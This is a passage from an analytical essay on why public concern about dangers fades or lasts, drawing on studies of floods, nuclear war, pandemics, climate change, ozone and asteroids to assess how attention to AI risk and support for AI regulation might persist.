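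The Democrats aren't united, though. Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer both help lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, but Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee through her primary, while Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer. The industry's supporters need fewer allies than its opponents do, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that spent over $1 million against two candidates who lost, has promised to oppose whomever the industry backs (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

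## How attention to other dangers faded

Groups on both sides of the fight over AI regulation already have plans for 2028. Public alarm about other dangers has often faded within a few years, usually long before anyone dealt with them.

### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of this fading comes from an American economist. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely focus for long on any one domestic problem, even an important one that continues, and that their interest tends to go through five stages:

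1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public does notice.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events frighten people, who also feel confident that society can solve the problem soon.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices, and that the problem comes partly from things millions of them enjoy. Cars cause smog, for example, but drivers want to keep them.
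4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the subject out of their minds, and others get bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage and is taking their attention.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but still more on average than before its discovery.

Catastrophic AI risk fits parts of Downs's cycle. Experts were alarmed for years before 2023, and the third stage resembles the argument that America would lose its lead over China if it slowed down. Concern about extinction then fell until late 2024. But there was little euphoria in 2023, when hardly anyone claimed that the problem would be easy to solve. The recovery of concern in 2025 could have been either a fifth-stage revival or a second discovery. Because Downs let the length of each stage vary from issue to issue, his cycle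 can fit nearly any series of polls, which makes it more useful as a list of reasons why people lose interest than as a forecast.

Downs also thought the public's sense of crisis mostly follows the issue-attention cycle rather than real conditions. That is less plausible for AI, because the systems have become far more capable since the first alarm.

He expected problems to go through the cycle if they had three characteristics to some degree. First, a minority, usually under 15% of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do, so nothing in most people's own lives keeps reminding them of it. AI takeover is an extreme case, since nobody has suffered from it yet. Second, the arrangements behind the problem bring large benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. AI meets this condition too, because investors and companies profit from it and about three-quarters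 of Americans now use it.

The remaining condition is that the problem isn't exciting, or no longer is. Downs's example is the city riots of the 1960s, which made Americans think about the causes of unrest for as long as television showed riots every night. AI doesn't currently meet this condition, because new models and runaway agents make good news stories. On Downs's account, attention to AI risk should last while AI remains a novelty, but could fade once AI becomes as unexciting as electricity.

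For campaigners, the most important part of the theory may be his claim that institutions created at the peak of interest almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's "War on Poverty" and still existed in 1972. But Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Head Start, a preschool programme that the office launched, still operates, but an AI safety institute has no constituency like the parents who can defend Head Start. American governments also tend to create and reorganise agencies when public concern about an issue is at its peak or just afterwards, so an institute that loses its purpose in a quiet period may not regain it for a long time.

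### The public as a thermostat

People can also stop demanding action because they think they have got some. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to the device that switches off the heating when a room is warm enough. Let P* be the amount of policy people want, P the amount they have, and R their demand for more. Then

$$\Delta R = \Delta P^{*} - \Delta P$$

where Δ means the change from one year to the next. Suppose people want regulation at 70 on some scale and have it at 50. If a new law raises it to 60, their demand for more falls from 20 to 10, even though they are as worried as before.

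Wlezien tested this with American surveys from 1977 to 1991, which asked whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on defence and other things. He measured net support as the percentage who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". Net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points for each 1% that Congress raised defence appropriations after inflation, allowing for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union.

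The effect wears off, though. With no change in appropriations or in feelings about the Soviet Union, net support rose by about 11.5 points a year. At that rate, it would recover from the 10% increase in a little over two years. The estimates rest on only 15 yearly observations, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

The thermostatic effect was much weaker for other subjects. A 1% increase in total spending on health, education, welfare, cities and the environment lowered net support by only 0.18 points. The model worked poorly for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, probably because the public hears little about what Congress decides on them. AI regulation looks more like space exploration than defence in this respect. Few voters could say what California's SB 53 requires, so the law probably satisfied few of them, and repealing such a law might alarm just as few.

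This could change as AI becomes more prominent and more partisan. *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, Niskanen Center, 2022) reports that television and newspapers give people a good idea of the direction of national policy, and that the whole public responds, including people who know little about politics. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) argues that the thermostat describes opinion on partisan issues, but not on nonpartisan issues or long-term cultural changes. Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on AI, so the thermostat may be starting to apply to it.

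If so, a weak measure could do harm. Wlezien found that the public responded to Congress's decisions about defence money, but not separately to actual spending. A much-publicised but unenforceable agreement, such as the White House accord of September 2026, might therefore reduce demand for regulation before it changed how anyone builds AI. ControlAI has this worry about half-measures. The comparison is imperfect because an appropriation, unlike the accord, commits the government to something, and voters may notice the difference.

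### How long people remember floods

Flood insurance costs money, so buying it is better evidence of worry than an answer to a pollster. In the United States, the federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for people who have just had a flood. Homeowners can look up official flood maps at any time, and most communities have decades of flood records, so homeowners should learn very little about their risk from one more flood.

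*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) compares the number of flood insurance policies per person before and after 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007. It controls for lasting differences between communities and for other events in each state each year. Policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and were 9% above their pre-flood level a year later. They then fell steadily, and after nine years the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

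The half-life of this effect is probably between three and six years, a rough estimate that assumes between a ninth and a third of the effect remained ten years after the flood. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers 153 counties in Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also found that purchases rose after floods and that the effect soon faded.

Some of Gallagher's other results bear on whether accidents with AI could build up concern. When a second flood hit the same community, insurance take-up rose and fell in the same way as after the first. People apparently didn't become less or more sensitive to floods, or learn to keep their policies. The cost of the flood made no clear difference to the increase, which was about the same after floods that cost less than the median of $20 per person as after more expensive ones. But every flood in the data was bad enough for the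 president to declare a disaster, so the finding doesn't cover minor floods.

People also responded to floods they had only seen on the news. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, insurance rose a third as much as in the flooded one and stayed up for six years. The response did not depend on whether the flooded town had a flood history like their own, although that would have been sensible to consider.

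Gallagher can't say how much of the decline is due to forgetting. The effect disappeared quickly in towns with growing populations and hardly declined in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers who had never seen the flood contributed to the decline. But counties where many people moved in each year showed no clear difference from the rest. The cause matters for AI because campaigners would need to remind the same people if individuals forget, but teach each new group if those who remember are being replaced. Such groups include voters who have just turned 18 and newly elected members of Congress.

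### How long villages stayed away from rivers

A much longer record comes from the Czech lands. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examined 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods, and measured how high each stood above the nearest river or stream. In the first generation (25 years) after a great flood, people founded settlements on higher ground. In the second, they went back to about the old height, and there was no further trend in the third and fourth. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory depends on living witnesses.

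CVPK, a Czech research centre, cites a modern parallel from The Economist. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the governor of Louisiana vowed that nothing like it would happen again. Congress authorised new flood defences, but they were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck the city 40 years later.

The Czech evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The move to higher ground was larger in the comparison area outside the Vltava river region than inside the region, where the risk of repeated floods was greater. The share of new settlements that people built inside flood zones also did not differ significantly before and after floods. People may have moved uphill without knowing where the danger ended, as Fanta and colleagues suggest, but something other than floods may also have affected where they built.

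People may also have returned to the rivers while still remembering the floods. A farmer needs water every day, while a great flood might come once in several generations, so he could remember his grandfather's stories and still decide to build near the river. Similarly, in Downs's third stage, people can lose interest in a solution because of its cost while remembering the danger. A government might relax its AI safety rules for the sake of faster growth even though its officials still believe the risk is real.

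### Attention that fades at two speeds

Attention to songs, films, patents, scientific papers and athletes falls quickly at first and then slowly. One explanation that fits the data well is that attention comes both from conversation, which soon dies down, and from records such as books, articles and databases, which people keep consulting for a long time.

Let u be the attention that comes from conversation and v the attention that comes from records. Conversation dies out at a rate p and turns into records at a rate r, while records lose their readers at a rate q:

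$$\frac{du}{dt} = -(p+r)u \qquad\qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = ru - qv$$

If conversation starts at N and there are no records yet, total attention S = u + v after t years is

$$S(t) = \frac{N}{p+r-q}\left[(p-q)e^{-(p+r)t} + re^{-qt}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks quickly because p + r is large. The second shrinks slowly because q is small, and after some years it is almost all that remains.

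As an invented example, let N be 100, p 0.4, r 0.1 and q 0.02 a year. Attention falls to 49 after two years, 25 after five and 18 after ten. Someone who saw only the first two years would infer a half-life of about two years and expect attention to be about 3 after ten years, instead of 18. If conversation turned into records twice as fast (r = 0.2), attention after ten years would be 28. This is the argument for MIRI's preference for books and websites over content that lasts for a news cycle.

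The evidence for the formula is strongest for 485,105 physics papers and 1.7 million patents, whose citations can be followed year by year. Comparing papers with the same number of earlier citations removes the advantage that well-known papers have, and the two-speed curve then fits better than a single exponential. For songs, films and athletes, the data only cover the popularity of old and new ones at about the same time. Old songs might therefore get fewer plays because people have forgotten them, or because they never appealed much to the people who use streaming services now.

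The fast phase lasts about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for athletes. Nobody has estimated it for a danger, and for AI it could plausibly fall inside or outside that range.

### What these rates mean for a danger that has not happened

The table compares how long the effects lasted.

| What faded | What people had experienced | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra flood insurance in flooded communities | A flood in their own community | About nine years |
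| Extra flood insurance in dry communities nearby | Television news of a flood | About six years |
| Founding villages on higher ground | A great flood, or stories about one | About 25 years |
| Conversation about songs | A hit song | 5.6 years |
| Conversation about athletes | A sporting career | 20 to 30 years |

These rates all describe how people forget something that happened. There has been no AI catastrophe, only warnings and small accidents. The closest comparison is with towns where people saw a flood only on television, and the effect there was weaker and shorter than in flooded towns. This suggests that alarm based on warnings alone fades even faster, since the television audience at least saw footage of a real flood. YouGov's extinction polls are compatible with a half-life of 14 months, which would fit this pattern, but they are also compatible with so many other half-lives that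 they provide little evidence for it.

Floods are also a poor guide to AI because flood risk stays about the same from year to year. Homeowners who drop their insurance after nine quiet years are probably making a mistake. The risk from AI may be rising or falling, so a person who worries less about it after nine quiet years may have good reasons. We can learn from flood research how fast memories fade, but not how people revise their beliefs about a changing danger.

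Lastly, these measures track different things. Homeowners and founders of villages spent money to act on their worry, while a poll respondent only has to say that she is concerned. Action probably fades sooner than belief, because people have other uses for the money. If so, polls could show concern about AI for decades after people have stopped doing anything about it.

### Nuclear war

The movement against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s is the closest precedent for a mass movement against a catastrophe that had not happened. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had broken down, and both were building new missiles. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal led to the Nuclear Freeze movement. Polls soon found that about seven in ten Americans supported a freeze.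 On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York's Central Park, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot.

The House of Representatives passed a resolution for a freeze on nuclear weapons in May 1983, but the Senate voted against a freeze that autumn. A year later Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 of the 50 states. Many people who supported the freeze must have voted for him. Similarly, many voters who now expect AI to cause extinction put other issues first.

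The timing fits Wlezien's thermostat model. In his data, defence appropriations rose fastest in 1981 and 1982. Americans' preferences on defence and social spending, which had grown more conservative during the 1970s, became less so over the rest of the 1980s. The data concern spending in general, so they can't show how many people feared nuclear war, but they suggest that the Freeze drew some of its support from people who felt the arms build-up had gone too far.

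The treaties came after the movement's peak. In December 1987, five years after the demonstration in Central Park, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to eliminate all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. START I, which made deep cuts in long-range weapons, followed in 1991. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed. The protests may have pushed Reagan towards negotiations and made a treaty popular when one became possible, but Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 and the Soviet Union's economic troubles probably mattered more. Campaigners in 1982 could not have known that Gorbachev would come to power.

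Fear of nuclear war then faded as the Cold War ended, even though tens of thousands of warheads remained. The world had about 70,000 of them in 1986 and still has about 12,000. Worrying less was reasonable rather than forgetful, because the two governments had much less reason to use the weapons. But people seem to have neglected the possibility that the hostility would return.

Fear of nuclear weapons came back quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The next month, an AP-NORC poll found that close to half of Americans were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons. A year later, two-thirds told YouGov they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Neither question has a comparable reading from the 1980s or from just before the invasion, so we can't tell whether the fear returned to its old level. But Americans evidently took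 the danger seriously again without another decade of campaigning.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes awareness of AI risk will survive quiet years, but most people know what a nuclear weapon does because the United States used two in 1945. They can stop thinking about nuclear war for 30 years and still know what to fear when a president threatens it. Someone who heard about superintelligence once, in 2023, may have much less to remember.

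Renewed fear did not save the treaties. The agreement on intermediate-range missiles had already collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The institutions that came out of the 1980s lasted about 30 years without much public attention, but they needed renewal when few voters were demanding it.

### Pandemics

Public health officials call their version of the cycle "panic and neglect". Governments spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back when it ends.

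| Outbreak | What governments did | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SARS, 2003 | Agreed on stronger International Health Regulations in 2005 | Most countries missed the 2012 deadline for building the required capacities |
| Ebola, 2014–16 | The US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money in December 2014 | The White House dissolved its global health security unit in 2018 |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Set up an international Pandemic Fund in 2022 and adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 | The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026 |

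Routine budgets show the neglect better than emergency ones. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the US government began paying hospitals to prepare for emergencies. The programme received $515 million in 2004 and $275.5 million in 2020, the year COVID-19 arrived. If we treat that as exponential decay towards zero, the half-life is about 18 years, or 12 after adjusting for inflation. Funding fell much more slowly than people drop flood insurance. Legislators usually start from last year's budget, so a programme can shrink for a long time before anyone decides to close it.

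Public attention to COVID-19 fell much faster than concern about pandemics. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem. By the summer of 2022, that share had fallen to the low single digits, although COVID-19 was still among the leading causes of death. In April 2023, over half of Americans still told YouGov that they were concerned about a pandemic ending humanity.

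COVID-19, which killed millions of people, also failed to produce the preparation that experts wanted. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, and Congress provided only a small part of it. Forgetting can't explain this, because COVID-19 was still spreading at the time. Part of the reason was that many Americans thought governments had done too much. More than half of the states passed laws limiting the emergency powers of governors or health officials. The thermostat model predicts this kind of reaction when policy goes beyond what people want, and partisan sorting made the reaction stronger. An AI disaster could have the same result if governments responded with measures that many people found worse than the danger.

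International action has also been slow. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than three years after deciding to negotiate one. Countries can't sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and tests that come from them, which they aimed to adopt by May 2026. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so even on that timetable it would come into force more than six years after the pandemic began. Funding has been cut too. WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than it first proposed, and in August 2025 the US government cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that arrived fastest in 2020.

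Still, earlier panics produced some useful work. After SARS, researchers in Texas developed a vaccine and had a batch ready for testing in 2016, but by then they couldn't find anyone to pay for human trials. But Ebola led several governments and foundations to set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to pay for vaccines that companies had no commercial reason to develop. In January 2020, when there were a few hundred confirmed cases of the new coronavirus, CEPI was already funding work on Moderna's vaccine.

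## What kept attention to other dangers alive

Some dangers have not followed the pattern of panic and neglect. Americans worry about climate change roughly as much as they ever have, 37 years after Gallup first asked them, though action on it has not lasted. Governments kept tightening the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and NASA keeps searching for dangerous asteroids, although few people think about either.

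### Climate change in the polls

Gallup asks Americans how much they worry about global warming or climate change. In 1989, about a third chose "a great deal", the highest of four answers. The table gives later highs and lows from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* and The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*.

| Year | Worry a great deal |
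| --- | --- |
| 2004 | 26% |
| 2007 | 41% |
| 2010 | 28% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2017 | 45% |
| 2020 | 46% |
| 2023 | 39% |
| 2026 | 44% |

Gallup's 2026 poll of 1,000 adults had a margin of error of 4 points (UPI, 2026). If the earlier polls were similar, the margin of error for the difference between two years is nearly 6 points. The fall after 2007 and the recovery by 2017 are far too large to be due to chance, but most of the movement since 2017 could be.

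About two-fifths of Americans have worried about climate change for a decade, but few think of it first when asked about the country's problems. In March 2026, the month of the 44% reading, fewer than 0.5% told Gallup that the environment, pollution or climate change was the country's most important problem. More people choose climate change when they are shown a list of issues, but that share has fallen. When Research!America had people choose the three most serious issues facing the country, 28.1% included climate change in 2023 and 14.5% in 2026. Part of that drop may come from changes to the list, since "political conflict" went from 27.2% in 2024 to exactly zero in 2026.

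### What moved concern between 2002 and 2010

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, the sociologists Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to explain the rise and fall around 2007. They combined 74 surveys of 84,086 people by six polling organisations, which had used 14 different questions between them. Their method, from the political scientist James Stimson, compares answers to a question only with answers to the same question at other times. Suppose one pollster's result goes from 40% to 44% between spring and autumn, and another's, from a more alarming question, goes from 60% to 66%. The levels differ, but both rose by a tenth, so the method records a rise of a tenth.

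The result was a quarterly index of concern, whose values roughly match the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a summary from Ohio State University, reports that the index stayed between 41 and 45 until 2005. It climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, fell below 45 by the end of 2008, rose briefly in spring 2009 and then returned to its old level.

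The researchers then looked for factors that had moved with the index. The table follows the ranking in CJR's *What Drives Public Opinion About Climate Change?* (2012) and Brulle and Jenkins's account in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012).

| Factor | How they measured it | Link with concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic leaders | Statements in Congress urging action | Raised it; one of the two strongest effects |
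| Republican leaders | Votes against environmental bills | Lowered it; the other strongest effect |
| The economy | Unemployment and GDP | Lowered it in the recession; next in strength |
| *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film | Mentions in the *New York Times* | Raised it strongly but briefly |
| Media coverage | Stories on three TV networks, in the *New York Times* and in three news magazines | Raised it, but mostly followed politicians and the economy |
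| War | American deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan | Lowered it |
| Scientific information | Journal papers, major reports, popular science magazines | None for papers, slight for the rest |
| Extreme weather | Droughts, hurricanes, heat and floods | None |

Information by itself had little effect, which is discouraging for anyone who pays to raise awareness. Concern was high only while news coverage was heavy and political leaders were also saying the problem was serious, and it dropped quickly when both stopped. Based on these results, a film can make up for the loss of both for about a year.

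The statistics are weaker than the clear ranking suggests. According to State of the Planet's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), the model accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but nine years of quarterly data give only 36 points, and a model with this many factors can fit that few fairly well by chance. When the researchers added the previous quarter's concern as another factor, none of the other factors remained statistically significant. They argue that this addition can hide real effects when the factors follow trends, and they cite methodological work that supports them. I consider the ranking plausible but not established.

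Causation could also run the other way, since politicians talk more about climate change when voters are worried. An experiment is better evidence of which causes which. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls with an experiment on 3,000 Americans and concluded that Democratic leaders' statements had made Republicans more sceptical of climate science. The earlier finding that such statements raised national concern could still hold if the statements persuaded more people than they put off.

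The finding about weather is the least secure. Carmichael and Brulle's *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* extended the analysis to 2013 and found that weather did have an effect. *Weather, Salience of Climate Change and Congressional Voting* reports that people search for "climate change" more when local temperatures are extreme or snow is unusually scarce, and that members of Congress take greener positions when their home state has unusual weather. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, the three years when most Americans reported a warm winter, Gallup found that worry was at least five points higher than the year before.

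National averages can hide such effects. 65% of people in the West said the winter of 2026 had been warmer than usual and 65% in the East said it had been colder, so any changes in their worry would partly cancel out. National averages could also hide changes in worry after an AI accident that hit one region or industry.

These results also complicate the model of inflow and forgetting, because they show that the inflow s can be negative. During the fall from 41% in 2007 to 25% in 2011, Republican leaders were attacking the idea that climate change was serious, and some people presumably changed their minds while still remembering the warnings they had heard. Assuming a floor of 20%, the half-life calculated from this fall is about two years, but it measures persuasion as well as forgetting.

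### How party division kept the issue alive and blocked laws

The high level of worry since 2017 comes entirely from Democrats and independents. The average share of Democrats who worry a great deal rose from 49% in 2009–2016 to 69% since 2017, and the share of independents rose from 29% to 45%. Among Republicans it fell from 15% to 11%, and in 2026 it was 6%.

Partisan division can sustain attention to a danger because it gives politicians a reason to keep talking about it. Senators please most of their own voters when they argue about climate change, Democrats by raising it and Republicans by mocking them for it, so both keep doing it. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), which analysed speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that members also changed what they said about climate change in response to news and outside events. So a storm or a scientific report gives both sides something new to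 argue about. The argument reminds Democrats who hear it of the danger, while reminding Republicans that climate change is the other party's cause.

The same division makes laws hard to pass. In 2009 a bill to limit greenhouse gases had strong backing. Its supporters had spent nearly $100 million by some estimates, and they had President Obama's support and allies such as Ford and BP, according to *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (2020). The public broadly accepted that the government should act, and a few Republican senators signalled support. The House passed the bill that June, but the Senate never voted on it. *Naming the Problem* says the elections of November 2010 then brought in dozens of Republicans who refused to negotiate over carbon controls.

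Democrats finally passed large climate subsidies in 2022 without a single Republican vote. That made the policy easy to undo. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has quickly reversed Biden-era and older climate policies. In May 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change. The gap between the parties has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked in 2018.

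Gallup suggests that the policy reversal may explain why worry about climate change is so high, as Wlezien's thermostatic model predicts. If so, each repeal renews public demand for a new law, which the next administration can then repeal. Americans could worry about climate change for decades without getting a policy that survives a change of president.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy it, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

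Halving would not have saved the ozone layer. The treaty worked because its authors included a procedure for tightening it:

1. Every country reports how much of each chemical it produces and trades.
2. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gives the schedule, which is "Beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter".
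3. Using these reviews, governments may decide on deeper cuts. Under the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, they must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that votes on it, and must try to reach consensus.
4. The decision then binds every member, without a new round of ratification. Only adding new chemicals requires an amendment that parliaments have to approve.

The fourth step matters most for attention. Strengthening a treaty normally takes public pressure each time, because each parliament has to act again. Under the Montreal Protocol, officials could strengthen the rules at a routine meeting that hardly anyone outside the field followed. They did so almost immediately. According to a United Nations handbook, the members met every year from 1989 to 1992 and tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992. The 1992 limits required rich countries to stop making CFCs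 by 1996, except for a few essential uses.

Some of the changes were tiny. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowers the ozone-damage rating of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. Voters would not demand such a correction, but without many like it the rules would gradually stop matching the science.

Other parts of the treaty gave countries reasons to take part. The *1987 Montreal Protocol* restricts members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and it also has articles on licensing and data reporting. A fund set up in 1990 pays poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Every country eventually joined.

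Substitutes for CFCs probably mattered as much as the treaty's design. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Consumers could still buy refrigerators, and the cost to most people was so low that the public never reached Downs's third stage, realising the cost.

One family of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the ozone treaty to cover them too. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) sets limits on HFCs from 2019 and lets members adjust the figures for how much each gas warms the planet. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, although most Republicans oppose climate measures. American chemical companies had lobbied for it because they made the next generation of substitutes.

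### Asteroids

Asteroid defence has had much less public attention than either of the other dangers. In 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, leaving dark marks that amateur astronomers could see, and members of the House asked NASA for a survey of large objects near Earth. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of those at least a kilometre across within ten years. NASA did so, on a budget that started at about $4 million a year.

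In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder target, to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years. In the law's findings, reprinted by Justia, Congress called near-Earth objects "a serious and credible threat to humankind". But Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that Congress didn't provide money for the search. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40% of the objects, and NASA could no longer meet the deadline.

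According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 16691*, the law required NASA to report to Congress on what it had done and spent, and to recommend within a year how to carry out the survey, with a budget. Funding still stayed very low for five years after the law passed. In 2008 Congress also told the White House to recommend which agency should protect the country from an incoming asteroid. American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* criticizes successive administrations for failing to answer.

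The money came for a different reason. The Obama administration wanted to move an asteroid into orbit around the moon and send astronauts to it, so NASA needed to find suitable asteroids. A presentation on NASA's budgets by The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, lists funding requests of about $4 million in 2005, $20 million in 2013 and $40 million in 2014. It concludes that outside events drive policy, while events inside the government drive funding. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* gives more credit to the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured well over a thousand people. Both explanations may be right about the 2014 request, but the increase to $20 million can't have been a reaction to the meteor, because governments draw up budgets in advance.

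The budget growth Dreier reports, more than 4,000% in ten years, implies about $160 million a year by 2019. The organisation behind the programme grew more slowly. In 2014 one full-time employee ran it, according to NASA OIG, the agency's internal watchdog. NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In 2022, 24 years after the first mandate, the office's DART mission deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid's small moon, and changed the moon's path, according to Payload's *Congress Examines NASA's Planetary Protection Duty*.

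Public worry can't explain this persistence. In YouGov's 2023 poll, asteroids were among the causes of extinction that worried Americans least. Mainzer, an astronomer who works on asteroid searches, told a House committee that large polls put protection from asteroids among the public's top two priorities for NASA. But people answering that question weigh asteroids only against other uses of NASA's budget, such as a trip to Mars.

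The programme's funding isn't secure either. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reports that the administration proposed in 2025 to cut NASA's science budget, which includes planetary defence, by 47%. That year a House subcommittee held a hearing to check progress on the survey Congress had ordered 20 years earlier, according to the hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025). The survey's target was useful even though it was missed, because it gave legislators and auditors a number to ask about long after the people who wrote the law had moved on.

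### Which causes survive the comparison

Several features could explain why attention or action lasts. The next table compares the three cases with pandemic preparation before 2020, a counterexample because governments kept letting it lapse.

| Possible cause | Climate (US) | Ozone | Asteroids | Pandemics before 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
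| Legal duty to report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent office and budget | Yes | Yes | Office only from 2016 | Yes, but the money shrank |
| Professional community | Large | Small | Small | Large |
| Repeated visible events | Often | The hole returns every year | Rarely | Every few years |
| Groups that gain from action | Yes | Yes, makers of substitutes | Astronomers and contractors | Few between outbreaks |
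| Powerful groups that lose | Yes | Few | None | Few |
| **Did action last?** | Governments reversed much of it | Yes | Yes, slowly | No |

Regular measurement, reporting and professional communities appear in every column, including the failures, so none of them is enough. They may still be necessary, because officials can't tighten a limit or audit a search without data. Lasting attention seems to depend on whether a report has consequences. A country that exceeds its CFC limit breaks a binding rule, and other members can discuss the breach at their next meeting. NASA's early reports on asteroids could show that it was behind schedule, but the only remedy was money, which Congress was free to withhold. The nuclear treaty New START also required the two sides to exchange data, but it still expired in 2026.

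A permanent office does less to keep attention on a danger than it appears to. NASA's asteroid office opened 18 years after the first mandate, so it can't explain why the programme survived until then. The office seems to have been created because the programme lasted, and then to have helped it continue by giving somebody the job of planning missions like DART. An office also needs money and staff. A title and one employee were enough to keep the asteroid programme alive, but not to complete the survey.

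Professional communities seem to influence mainly officials. Brulle and colleagues found that ordinary scientific papers did not raise public concern about climate change, yet atmospheric chemists persuaded diplomats to rewrite the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and a handful of astronomers kept asking Congress for asteroid surveys. In both the ozone and asteroid cases, the scientists were asking for something fairly cheap.

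Visible events help prompt new policy. The comet that hit Jupiter, the Chelyabinsk meteor and the ozone hole all preceded it, but pandemics and extreme weather also recur and have not produced steady action. The interests involved explain more of the difference. Companies could make money from protecting the ozone layer, and nobody loses much from a search for asteroids, whereas oil producers and many consumers expect to pay for climate policy. Pandemic preparation had few determined opponents before 2020, but also few supporters who would notice a funding cut in a year without an outbreak. The pattern is worth taking seriously, though four cases are too few to establish a general rule.

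### The dangers nobody studied

The comparison is biased toward dangers that stayed on the agenda, because people write books about those, while forgotten dangers leave few polls and little research. Studying the available cases more carefully can't remove this bias. Suppose 100 dangers once alarmed the public, ten of them stayed on the agenda, and eight of those ten had regular scientific reports. To tell whether the reports helped, we would also need to know how many of the 90 forgotten dangers had them. If 72 did, the share would be 80% in both groups, and the reports would have made no difference.

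Self-replicating nanotechnology is one of the forgotten dangers. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that tiny machines that copy themselves might consume the living world, and his warning was widely covered. A 2003 American law provided for a coordination office and regular outside reviews of nanotechnology. The office and the reviews continued, but the fear disappeared, mainly because nobody came close to building such machines. This was a failure of attention only if the danger was real. Some dangers were rightly forgotten, and counting those as failures would overstate the importance of whatever kept attention to other dangers alive.

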